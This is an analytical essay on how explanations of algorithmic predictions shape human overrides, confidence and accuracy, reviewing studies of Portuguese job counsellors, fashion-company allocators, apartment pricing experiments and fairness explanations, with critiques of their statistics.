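Counsellors' ratings of their confidence did not reflect the loss of accuracy. The third regression gives the following differences, on the five-point scale, between the centres with and without explanations.

| What the counsellor did | College not listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept "high" | −0.006 | +0.165 |
| Changed it | +0.102 | −0.058 |

When the explanation listed college, counsellors were more confident in the predictions they kept, although those predictions were less often right. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced the counsellors' confusion. Seeing the algorithm's reason may have resolved any doubts for those who decided to accept it.

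Wan and colleagues also say that the explanation reduced confidence when counsellors changed a prediction. They base this on a coefficient of −0.331, which measures only how the effect of listing college differs between changed and kept predictions. Adding the other coefficients shows that confidence in changed predictions was only 0.058 points lower than at the centres without explanations, with a standard error of about 0.04. The study therefore gives little evidence that confidence fell when counsellors changed a prediction, though it gives good evidence that confidence rose when they kept one.

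This matters for any organisation that uses confidence to decide which cases need a second look. Overrides of predictions for graduates were about 19 points less likely to be right with the explanation, but the counsellors who made them were almost as sure of themselves. (The 2022 paper by Wan and colleagues uses the confidence ratings to study explanations that match what counsellors already believe.)

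### Other reasons for the result

The biggest weakness is that there were only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if explanations had no effect, the centres that received them would show the largest possible drop in accuracy one time in 20, and the largest difference in either direction one time in ten. A test based on the actual random assignment therefore cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. Wan and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the effect of listing college, apparently by treating the 5,728 predictions as independent.

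Predictions made at the same centre are affected by the same managers, local employers and work habits, so they carry less information than the same number of independent predictions. With about 955 predictions per centre, even a correlation of 0.01 between the results of cases at the same centre would make the standard error of a simple comparison between centres about 3.2 times as large. The standard error on the general loss of 3.5 points would rise from 1.5 to about 4.9, and the loss could then easily be due to chance.

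The additional loss of 10.4 points is harder to dismiss, because counsellors at a better centre should be better with both graduates and non-graduates, and that difference cancels out. A difference would remain if some centres were particularly good at assessing graduates. In the 2022 paper, the two groups of counsellors did not differ significantly in age, education, length of service or gender. They did differ in the number of candidates per month (p = 0.04), and a busier counsellor might handle unusual cases differently.

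The Swiss experiment avoided this problem. Its 3,183 job seekers had 86 caseworkers, each of whom saw the algorithm's prediction for some job seekers and not for others. Arni and Körtner could therefore compare each caseworker's decisions with and without the prediction. A similar experiment with explanations would be far more convincing, although counsellors assessing a candidate without an explanation might remember what they had learned from earlier ones.

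The pandemic also began in the middle of the Portuguese experiment. *How Differential Robustness Creates Disparate Impact* (Wan, Zejnilović and Lavado, 2023) reports that the share of people rated "medium" or "low" who then became long-term unemployed rose from 37.5% before the pandemic to 71.3% after it began. It rose to 78.1% for service workers but only 47.4% for industrial workers. A counsellor who lowered a graduate's risk rating in early 2020 did so just before the job market worsened sharply. In a normal year, more of those overrides might have been right.

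The regression adjusts for the quarter in which people registered, but not for the possibility that the pandemic hit graduates harder around some centres than others. If it hit them harder around the centres with explanations, overrides there would look worse, but kept predictions would look better because more of the people rated "high" would have stayed out of work. Kept predictions looked worse, so the pandemic is unlikely to account for the whole result. But the evidence on this point is weak, because the drop of 7.3 points has a standard error of about 3.5 even before allowing for the small number of centres.

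The assessments may also have changed the outcomes. A "high" assessment is meant to bring support, and if the support works, the candidate finds a job and the assessment counts as a mistake. Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues hoped that explanations would help counsellors choose more suitable support. If explanations did help, the predictions that counsellors kept at the centres with explanations would look less accurate because candidates there had received better support. Better support would not easily explain why the overrides were also less accurate.

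Finally, the evidence for belief conflict comes from one feature, college education, and anything else unusual about graduates could produce the same result. It would be useful to repeat the analysis with a feature on which counsellors and the algorithm agreed, such as being over 56, and see whether listing it left accuracy unchanged. Wan and colleagues report no such check. They show that explanations mentioning college were associated with worse decisions. Belief conflict could reasonably account for this, but they don't establish that it does.

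### A small effect across all candidates

The first report on the experiment, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

The two findings are compatible. The 2023 paper on the pandemic analyses 32,610 predictions of "medium" or "low" from the same pilot, so the 5,728 "high" predictions were about 15% of the total. A loss of 3.5 points on those predictions would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. Even if every "high" prediction had come with college on the list, a loss of 13.9 points would lower overall accuracy by only about two points. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed in an average over all candidates. The two papers may also have measured quality differently, because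 the earlier one appeared in 2021 and the researchers did not collect the final outcomes until that December.

A small average effect may still matter to people rated "high", whom the service most wants to reach. A graduate may miss out on help she needs if a counsellor wrongly lowers the estimate of her risk. But Wan and colleagues found the conflict by searching for it after the experiment, and a result from one subgroup needs stronger confirmation than a planned comparison of all candidates.

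### When a belief conflict could help

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions if the person's belief reflects information the algorithm lacks. An explanation that drew attention to the conflict would then help the person override the prediction for a good reason. They add that an organisation can't know in advance whether the conflict will improve decisions or make them worse.

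Counsellors probably know some things that the algorithm does not. In the interviews before the Portuguese experiment, they said that a person's apparent motivation was important to their decisions. The employment service had no record of motivation, so the researchers used people's reasons for leaving the register as a rough substitute. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about job seekers.

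The Portuguese results offer some support too. Without explanations, counsellors were better at choosing which predictions to override for graduates than for other candidates. This suggests they knew something useful about individual graduates, even if their general belief about degrees was wrong or out of date. The explanation may have shifted their attention from the individual graduate to whether degrees matter.

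An organisation could therefore run a year-long trial of the algorithm without explanations and check whether counsellors' overrides are right more often for some kinds of candidate than for others. It would then know where to encourage counsellors to disagree, at least until the job market changed.

### Four proposals for better communication

Wan and colleagues conclude that telling people which features influenced a prediction is not enough. They make four proposals, none of which they tested.

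They first want someone to explain to counsellors how the developers trained the model and why it might link a degree with a higher risk of unemployment. A counsellor could then decide whether the reason applied to the person in front of her. Some decision makers seem to want this kind of explanation. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* (2021) reports that child-welfare screeners had limited interest in how a model worked but wanted to know why its prediction differed from their intuition. However, nobody may know why the model links a degree with unemployment, and a plausible guess could persuade counsellors even if it were false.

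The second proposal is reciprocity, meaning that the algorithm should also take account of what the counsellor knows and believes. The Fribourg system partly did this. After the first meeting, caseworkers recorded their impressions of the job seeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and the algorithm used these in its prediction. When a caseworker disagreed with a prediction, it already reflected at least some of what she knew. But the algorithm had no information about her general beliefs, such as whether a degree protects people from unemployment.

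Wan and colleagues also want the two sides to be able to negotiate by exchanging arguments and evidence, identifying biases and comparing how confident they are. The screen in the Portuguese experiment didn't allow any of this. A counsellor who disagreed about college could change the assessment, but she couldn't ask how other graduates with similar histories had fared. A language model could now have this kind of conversation, but it might also make a wrong prediction persuasive, as GPT-4o's rationales did with the medical students.

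The last proposal is a shared reality, in which counsellors learn what happened to candidates and where they and the algorithm went wrong. Counsellors in the experiment received no such feedback, so those who were wrong about graduates had no systematic way to find out. Feedback would be slow, because it takes a year to know whether someone has become long-term unemployed, and by then the job market may have changed. It could also mislead, as case-by-case feedback apparently did in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment. Counsellors would probably learn more from a summary of outcomes for several hundred graduates than from one graduate who recently found a job.

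## How prior beliefs decide which explanations people accept

A counsellor who objects to seeing "college" on a list of risk factors is judging the explanation by what she already believes about degrees. People also do this when they agree with an explanation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. In their 2022 paper on the Portuguese job centres, Wan and colleagues tested whether counsellors become more confident when explanations match their beliefs.

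### Explanations that match the counsellors' own reasons

To find out which features mattered to the counsellors, the researchers ran a LASSO regression on the counsellors' final assessments and increased the penalty until only seven features remained. These included age, receipt of the social integration subsidy and previous long-term unemployment. For each candidate, they counted how many of the seven were among the six features that SHAP picked out. They then compared counsellors' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, for candidates with at least four matches and candidates with none.

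| | No matches | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

Wan and colleagues report the gap between the two differences, 0.284, as a relative increase in confidence. Nearly all of it comes from a loss of confidence when the list contained nothing the counsellors seemed to think important. A list full of familiar reasons hardly raised confidence. The gap shrinks to 0.078 if the comparison group includes cases with one match, so the large figure depends on an unusual set of cases.

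Even a relative difference in confidence could affect decisions. Wan and colleagues imagine two job applicants with equally good predictions, one attributed to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. An employer who values PhDs will be more confident in the first applicant and may hire that person, although the predictions give no reason to prefer either. The study measured confidence, not accuracy, so it does not show that such choices were worse.

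The researchers' measure of matches has two problems. Counsellors saw the algorithm's rating first, so some of the seven "counsellors' features" may really be the algorithm's. The measure also ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the rating. In a further analysis of cases where counsellors lowered a rating, the researchers treated a college degree as one of the counsellors' own reasons for doing so. If a counsellor saw "college" listed as a reason for a graduate's "high" rating and then lowered the rating, the 2022 paper would count this as a match with her beliefs, while the 2024 paper would count it as a belief conflict.

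### Which lessons people keep

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied what people learn from explanations and whether they still apply it once the explanations are gone. In its experiment, 607 people played an investment game as investors. Each had 10 units and could keep them or hand them to a borrower, who would either repay, leaving the investor with 20, or keep everything. The investor saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then decided again on the first ten borrowers without help. With each prediction, half of the participants saw a LIME explanation, with coloured bars showing how each trait had affected it.

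People initially gave the most weight to agreeableness. The explanations showed that this trait hardly affected the prediction, while competitiveness counted heavily against repayment and patience counted in favour. Compared with predictions alone, explanations more than tripled the weight people gave to competitiveness, nearly doubled the weight on patience and cut the weight on agreeableness by 45%.

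When the explanations disappeared, people continued to give extra weight to competitiveness and patience, which they had already believed mattered in the direction the explanations showed. They went back to weighting agreeableness about as they had at the start. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people keep the lessons that confirm their beliefs and drop those that contradict them. This is reasonable, but it rests on three traits, and agreeableness differs from the other two in more than one way. According to the working paper, also titled *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), the lasting changes occurred mainly among people who thought the AI was at least 75% accurate.

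The explanations made decisions worse. People chose correctly 57.5% of the time with explanations and 63.1% with predictions alone. In the working paper, explanations also raised the override rate from 22.6% to 27.8%. One sentence there describes this as more rubber-stamping, but a higher override rate means less of it. Essentially all the additional overrides were mistakes. With only two options, every override is either productive or harmful, so if overrides rose by 5.2 points while accuracy fell by 5.6, harmful overrides must have risen by about 5.4 points and productive ones fallen by about 0.2.

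Many of these mistakes involved very competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. People with explanations overrode that prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Participants had been wary of competitive borrowers from the start, and a long red bar in the explanation seemed to confirm their view. They gave that bar more weight than the prediction, which already took competitiveness and other factors into account. They rejected good predictions because part of the explanation matched their beliefs, whereas counsellors at the job centres may have done so because the explanation contradicted theirs.

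### Property experts and the price of a balcony

In the investment game, the researchers had to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In a further experiment with 153 German property professionals, Bauer and colleagues asked about beliefs directly, before showing any explanation. The experts used sliders to show how much they thought a balcony, the city (Frankfurt or Cologne) and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered an apartment's price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros, and afterwards entered their beliefs again.

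Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by €299 on average, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Experts learned nothing detectable about individual features from the predictions alone. For experts who saw explanations, the table shows how much further their final beliefs moved for each additional €100 in the SHAP value, both when that value had the same sign as the expert's belief and when it had the opposite sign.

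| Confidence in the original belief | Explanation contradicts it | Explanation confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

Confident experts learned as much as unsure ones from explanations that matched their beliefs, but less than half as much from explanations that contradicted them. Bauer and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias, which other research has found to be strongest for firmly held beliefs. Confirming explanations influenced confident experts by €30 more than contradicting ones did, and unsure experts by €11 more. The evidence that confidence matters is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

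The explanations also affected how the experts priced apartments in another market. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €650 and a low share took off about €610. All the experts then priced an apartment without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. Those who had seen explanations gave an average of €6,092 in a district with many Green voters and €3,140 in one with few. This gap of about €2,950 is more than twice the gap in the explanations, while experts who had worked without help earlier had a gap of about €480. The averages come from small groups, so the exact sizes are unreliable, and the experts who had seen explanations were not significantly more or less accurate in Chemnitz than the other groups. But an organisation that tested explanations only on the task they were built for would miss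 this effect.

### Reasons that look like prejudice

People may also reject a feature because they think it should not count, whether or not it predicts anything. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, a second saw LIME highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". To keep the recommendations the same, the researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which both gave the same answer.

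*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words made it appear to use job-related words and 2.54 when it appeared to use gendered ones. People in the gendered group were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, but the additional overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not significant.

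The choice of biographies made this result likely. The AI labelled six women as teachers and six men as professors, and it was right about three in each group. Someone who suspected sexism and overrode all twelve recommendations would be right half the time, the same as someone who accepted them all. The experiment shows that gendered words make people suspicious, but it could not show much benefit from suspicion, even if suspicion would help people catch a real algorithm's errors.

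The overrides did make the errors more equal. Without explanations, people wrongly labelled 41% of the women professors as teachers, but only 22% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that people did this by shifting mistakes from one group to another. They corrected more of the women professors whom the AI had called teachers, but also wrongly relabelled more women teachers as professors. An employer worried about overlooking women might still want that tradeoff, even though it doesn't mean people got better at detecting the AI's errors.

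### How a model can discriminate without using gender

People who trust a model because its explanations never mention gender are relying on a poor test. Suppose 1,000 equally creditworthy men and 1,000 equally creditworthy women apply for loans, and 300 of the women attended women's colleges. The lender's model has no gender column, but it refuses everyone from a women's college and 20% of everyone else, so it refuses 200 men and 440 women. The explanation for the 300 refusals lists "university", which looks like an ordinary fact about education but is here a proxy for gender, meaning a feature that stands in for it.

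Leaving gender out can cause unfairness. If women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a model that leaves out gender will overstate the women's risk. Most readers would think worse of an explanation that lists gender, although the model that uses it might be fairer to women.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) took loan applications from a lending website and added either the applicant's gender or a university, which served as a proxy for gender. They trained models to be biased against women or against applicants from women's colleges. Feature attributions helped people notice the unfairness when the feature was gender, but not when it was university. Telling people about the model's bias and which universities were associated with women made them more aware of the unfairness and more likely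 to predict that applicants from the disadvantaged group would repay their loans.

Noticing the bias was not enough to make people resist it. In both versions, explanations alone led people to accept more of the model's biased decisions. This conflicts with the professor and teacher experiment, where gendered explanations led people to override the model more often. The difference may be due to how the explanations presented gender, though neither experiment tested this. Highlighting "she" in a biography as evidence that someone is a teacher is hard to defend, whereas "gender" in the loan explanations was one bar among several, and the others may have looked sensible.

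Another approach is to tell people explicitly about fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which such explanations slightly improved people's performance but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The paper also warns that designers are likely to influence users' decisions through the fairness criterion they choose.

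### What people say when they override

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied why people override an AI's predictions by asking 26 participants to think aloud. Each participant first judged 16 cases without the AI, guessing either a person's income from a profile or their profession from a biography. They then judged the same cases again with the AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. Half of the predictions came with LIME explanations. The others each came with two similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each case.

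People drew on beliefs about three things when they overrode a prediction:

- The answer itself. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored the AI's prediction of a low income.
- The features. A participant might think that age should count for more than education, and treat an explanation that said otherwise as a sign of a mistake.
- The AI's weaknesses. Some discounted predictions that gave weight to gender, or noticed that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases.

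People's beliefs about the features did not always lead them to override the prediction. In ten decisions about biographies, people who had been right on their own followed a wrong prediction after seeing a LIME explanation. In four of these, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway. Others adjusted their reading to make the explanation fit. One person saw the prediction "professor" with medical words highlighted, decided that it "could be medical professor", and accepted it.

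Disagreeing with features could also lead people to abandon a right answer. When the person's first answer and the AI's were both right, people with LIME explanations switched to a wrong answer in six of 95 instances, mostly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. Nobody who was shown similar cases instead did this.

People also did better with similar cases than with LIME when the AI was wrong. Those who had been right on their own kept the right answer in 24 of 38 decisions with similar cases and 13 of 31 with LIME. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIME's bars and highlights distract people from the case before they have formed a view, while examples let them judge it first. Overall accuracy with similar cases was about 71% on both tasks, compared with about 60% for people alone and 62.5% for the AI. With LIME, it was 61% for incomes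 and 64% for biographies. The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. No one saw predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the harm came from the LIME explanations and how much from the predictions.

### Confidence after a disagreement

Strong beliefs about the answer protect people from bad advice only if those beliefs are usually right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. Each additional point of confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. Reading an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate, with scores of 49.8% before and 48.8% after. The AI had historically been right about 76% of the time, so many people would have done better if they had trusted their first answer less. The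 experiment measured confidence in answers, not beliefs about features, so it does not show whether the explanations reassured people by matching what they already believed.

Disagreement alone can also reduce confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, 440 people predicted how much money their partner had given them. The researchers then showed each person an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which they had set above or below the person's own. Confidence fell, and fell most among people who rejected the advice.

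According to Salvador, participants saw only an estimate, with no reasons for it, so the study did not test explanations. It also had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have come from being asked twice. But the finding suggests that a person who overrides a prediction may feel less sure of a decision that is no worse than before. An employer who treats low confidence as a sign of a bad override could discourage good ones.

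### When it is rational to reject an odd explanation

People who reject explanations that contradict their beliefs are not necessarily biased. An experienced doctor who sees a diagnosis explained by the patient's shoe size should become more doubtful. Whether she should override depends on how much more often explanations look odd to her when the prediction is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{odd})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{odd})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{right})}$$

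Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A doctor with good knowledge finds the explanation odd for 50% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones. In 100 cases, she will see ten odd explanations with wrong predictions and eight with right ones. If the explanation is all she has to go on, she should override the algorithm when it looks odd, and 56% of her overrides will be correct. A colleague with mistaken beliefs finds 30% of explanations odd whether the prediction is right or wrong. He will see six odd explanations with wrong predictions and 24 with right ones, so if he follows the same rule, four in five of his overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

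With this algorithm, odd explanations must be more than four times as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones for overriding to improve accuracy. With an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as common. A person therefore needs better knowledge to justify overriding a more accurate algorithm.

Knowing a lot about causes may not be enough to judge an explanation well. A counsellor who correctly believes that degrees help people find work can still wrongly distrust a model that links degrees with long-term unemployment, because the features a model uses to predict an outcome need not cause it.

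A similar argument casts some doubt on the evidence of confirmation bias among the property experts. Bauer and colleagues say that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs, but that holds only if she knows how reliable the explanation is. Otherwise, the fact that an explanation surprises her is a reason to think it unreliable.

For example, an expert might be 90% sure that balconies raise prices. She thinks the explanations are either always right about the direction of an effect or no better than a coin toss, and that both are equally likely.

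| | Explanation: balconies raise prices | Explanation: balconies lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief that explanations are reliable | 50% → 64% | 50% → 17% |
| Her belief that balconies raise prices | 90% → 96% | 90% → 75% |

She follows the rules of probability exactly, yet she trusts the explanation more when it agrees with her. An expert with no opinion about balconies would keep the reliability at 50% either way. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that confident experts discounted contradictory explanations much more than unsure ones did. Their results may therefore reflect sensible doubts about the explanations as well as bias.

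She can be rational in this sense and still be wrong. If balconies do lower prices in that market, she has read a correct explanation, judged it probably worthless, and remained 75% sure of something false.

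## When people think they understand the model better than they do

Even an explanation that contradicts nothing people believe can lead them to override a prediction. Someone who can see how a model works may feel able to find and correct its mistakes. But a person can know how a model calculates its answers without knowing which answers are wrong, and may then confidently override good predictions.

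### Two algorithms at a fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on this at a large fashion company, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few handbags runs out and loses sales, while one that gets too many holds stock that another shop could have sold.

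For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from an algorithm they could easily understand, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with other information, such as promotions and holidays.

When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the unreadable model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. Brown reports that where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. The additional overrides therefore probably did more harm than good, though Brown doesn't give the size of these effects.

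DeStefano and colleagues had expected the readable algorithm to do better, so they held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why it had not. Ten were allocators, two were managers and two had developed the algorithms. The researchers came up with two possible explanations.

The first is overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a recommendation because you think you understand how it was made better than you do. Suppose a shop sold four handbags three weeks ago, six the next week and eight last week, and the algorithm weights those weeks 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends 6.6 handbags, rounded to seven. An allocator who knows the rule can see that it lags behind rising sales, and she may send ten. She may be right about the trend, or the eight may include several that one customer bought as presents. If the machine-learning model recommends seven, she has no calculation to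 question. Brown reports that allocators often made up stories connecting the readable algorithm's inputs to its recommendations, and overruled it as a result.

The second idea, "social proofing", concerns the unreadable model. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. Since they could not check its reasoning themselves, they relied on the judgement of people who shared their knowledge and experience.

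### What the interviews can establish

The interviews are good evidence that allocators reasoned in these ways, but much weaker evidence that this reasoning caused the difference between the two algorithms. The researchers already knew the result they wanted to explain, and people are often unsure why they made a routine decision weeks earlier.

The unreadable algorithm also used more data than the readable one, and the allocators' colleagues had helped to build it. DeStefano et al. attribute the result to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and a model that allocators could not examine. To separate these two factors, a company would need to test readable and unreadable models, each with and without colleagues' help.

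Some of the overrides may also have been sensible. An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Monday has a good reason to raise a three-week average that ignores promotions. To show that allocators were overconfident, researchers would have to compare how well allocators thought they understood the algorithm with how well they actually did, for example by asking them to predict its next recommendation.

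### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who could all see eight facts about each apartment. Some had no model, and the others saw one of four versions. Each version used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and either displayed the weights or hid them. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

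Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of 12 more, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

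| Comparison | New York prices | Scaled-down prices |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output: two visible weights against the other versions | 0.88 better | 0.98 better |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Correcting the model on a very odd apartment: visible weights against hidden ones | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse |

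People who saw the two weights understood the model better, at least well enough to predict its answers. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though people would have done better on average by simply adopting its predictions. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident that the model was right, but their estimates did not reflect this, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

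One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million to its prediction. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of the mistake on their screens, yet they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not see the weights.

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price. They judged the prediction too high because the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and people without a model did give lower estimates. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People who could see the model's weights ended up further from its true price in both experiments, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. When the model's price is too high and people adjust it downwards, estimates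 further from the true price should generally be closer to the model's prediction, so this second result is hard to interpret.

### Why visible weights got in the way

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of the tasks. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard anything about a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, participants who could see the model's weights corrected its large mistakes about as well as everyone else. On ordinary apartments, they also moved no further towards the model's predictions than the others did.

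In the 2021 published version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. In the earlier experiments, people who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated price quite accurately, and this guess may have influenced their own estimates. The weights may also have given people so much to look at that they didn't notice the bathrooms.

The fourth experiment tested the second idea. The researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, and they gave some participants a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Visible weights again made people who didn't get the message worse at correcting large mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those who did.

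The harm came back when nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so guessing cannot fully explain it. The result fits information overload better. But a message pointing out an odd apartment would help anyone who had missed it for any reason, including people who stopped looking because the arithmetic seemed sound.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights were the least able to guess the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors. This somewhat resembles the overconfidence that DeStefano and colleagues describe, in which people adjust a model they do not understand. But these people could equally have been confused, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

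The allocators overrode a readable model too often, while the apartment participants corrected one too little. This may be because the allocators received recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, which gave them something to troubleshoot. The apartment participants had to notice problems themselves, and the display of weights drew their attention to the formula instead of the apartment.

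### When an algorithm looks too simple

Tapestry's readable algorithm was little more than an average, and allocators may have thought an average was not good enough. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) tested how people react to learning that an algorithm is simple. They had 509 online workers forecast demand for ten products from a chart of the previous ten periods. The workers then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own.

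Everyone received the same numbers. One group learned nothing about the algorithm. A second learned that it averaged the last ten periods. A third learned that it was a neural network and received the calculations needed to reproduce its answer. The researchers had generated demand figures that varied randomly around a constant level, so the average was the best possible forecast.

| What people learned about the algorithm | How well they said they understood it (out of 7) | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecasts |
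|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 |

People relied least on the algorithm they understood best, and their errors were 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about it. The algorithm's own average error was 66, so every group would have done best by adopting its forecasts unchanged.

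Participants also rated whether the method was complex enough for the task. Those who thought it too simple gave its advice less weight, and the more inadequate they thought it, the less they used it. Thinking it too complex made no significant difference. Haubitz and colleagues conclude that simple algorithms disappoint people who expect something more sophisticated. That is a reasonable reading, but people gave these ratings after their final forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the method by calling it too simple.

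These participants understood the algorithm, since averaging is simple and they had the same ten numbers. But they wrongly thought they could do better, perhaps by seeing patterns in random variation. An explanation can therefore encourage bad overrides even when it gives people an accurate picture of the model.

Asking people what they want would not have revealed the problem either. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students in an operations management class about a hypothetical managerial task, and about 95% wanted to know how an algorithm worked. The same students then chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that picked the parts with the most value per unit of weight. Students who were given an explanation of this rule followed the algorithm's advice less often than those who were not, although its solutions were the best available. *Keep It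 Mystic?*, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, reports the same pattern in an earlier forecasting experiment, where explaining a simple but optimal algorithm improved people's understanding but made their forecasts worse.

In both the forecasting and the spare-parts tasks, the algorithm was as good as it could be, so overriding it could not help on average. A company's sales are less orderly, so a three-week average can be too simple for a shop in December, and an allocator who thinks so may know something that the algorithm does not take into account.

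### Averaging when you know something the algorithm does not

A model may be very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but you should ignore it if you know that the person has just broken a leg. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem. The right response is to override the model when you have such information and otherwise follow it.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to do something cruder. They take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's,

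$$\text{final}=w\times\text{own}+(1-w)\times\text{algorithm}$$

and use much the same weight w every time, whether or not they know anything useful. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice-weighting.

To see why it fails, suppose an allocator is forecasting sales of two bags. She knows that a promotion will add 60 sales of the first bag, but the algorithm has no data on the promotion. She has no extra information about the second bag.

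| | Bag with a promotion | Bag without one |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Her own forecast | 150 | 120 |
| Halfway between the two | 125 | 110 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus what only she knows | 160 | 100 |

She splits the difference between her forecast and the algorithm's, so she follows the algorithm too closely on the first bag and not closely enough on the second. No single weight on the algorithm's forecast would give the right answer for both. Even if she ignored the algorithm, she would be ten short on the first bag, because her own forecast misjudges ordinary demand. She should start from the algorithm's number and adjust it only for the effect of the promotion.

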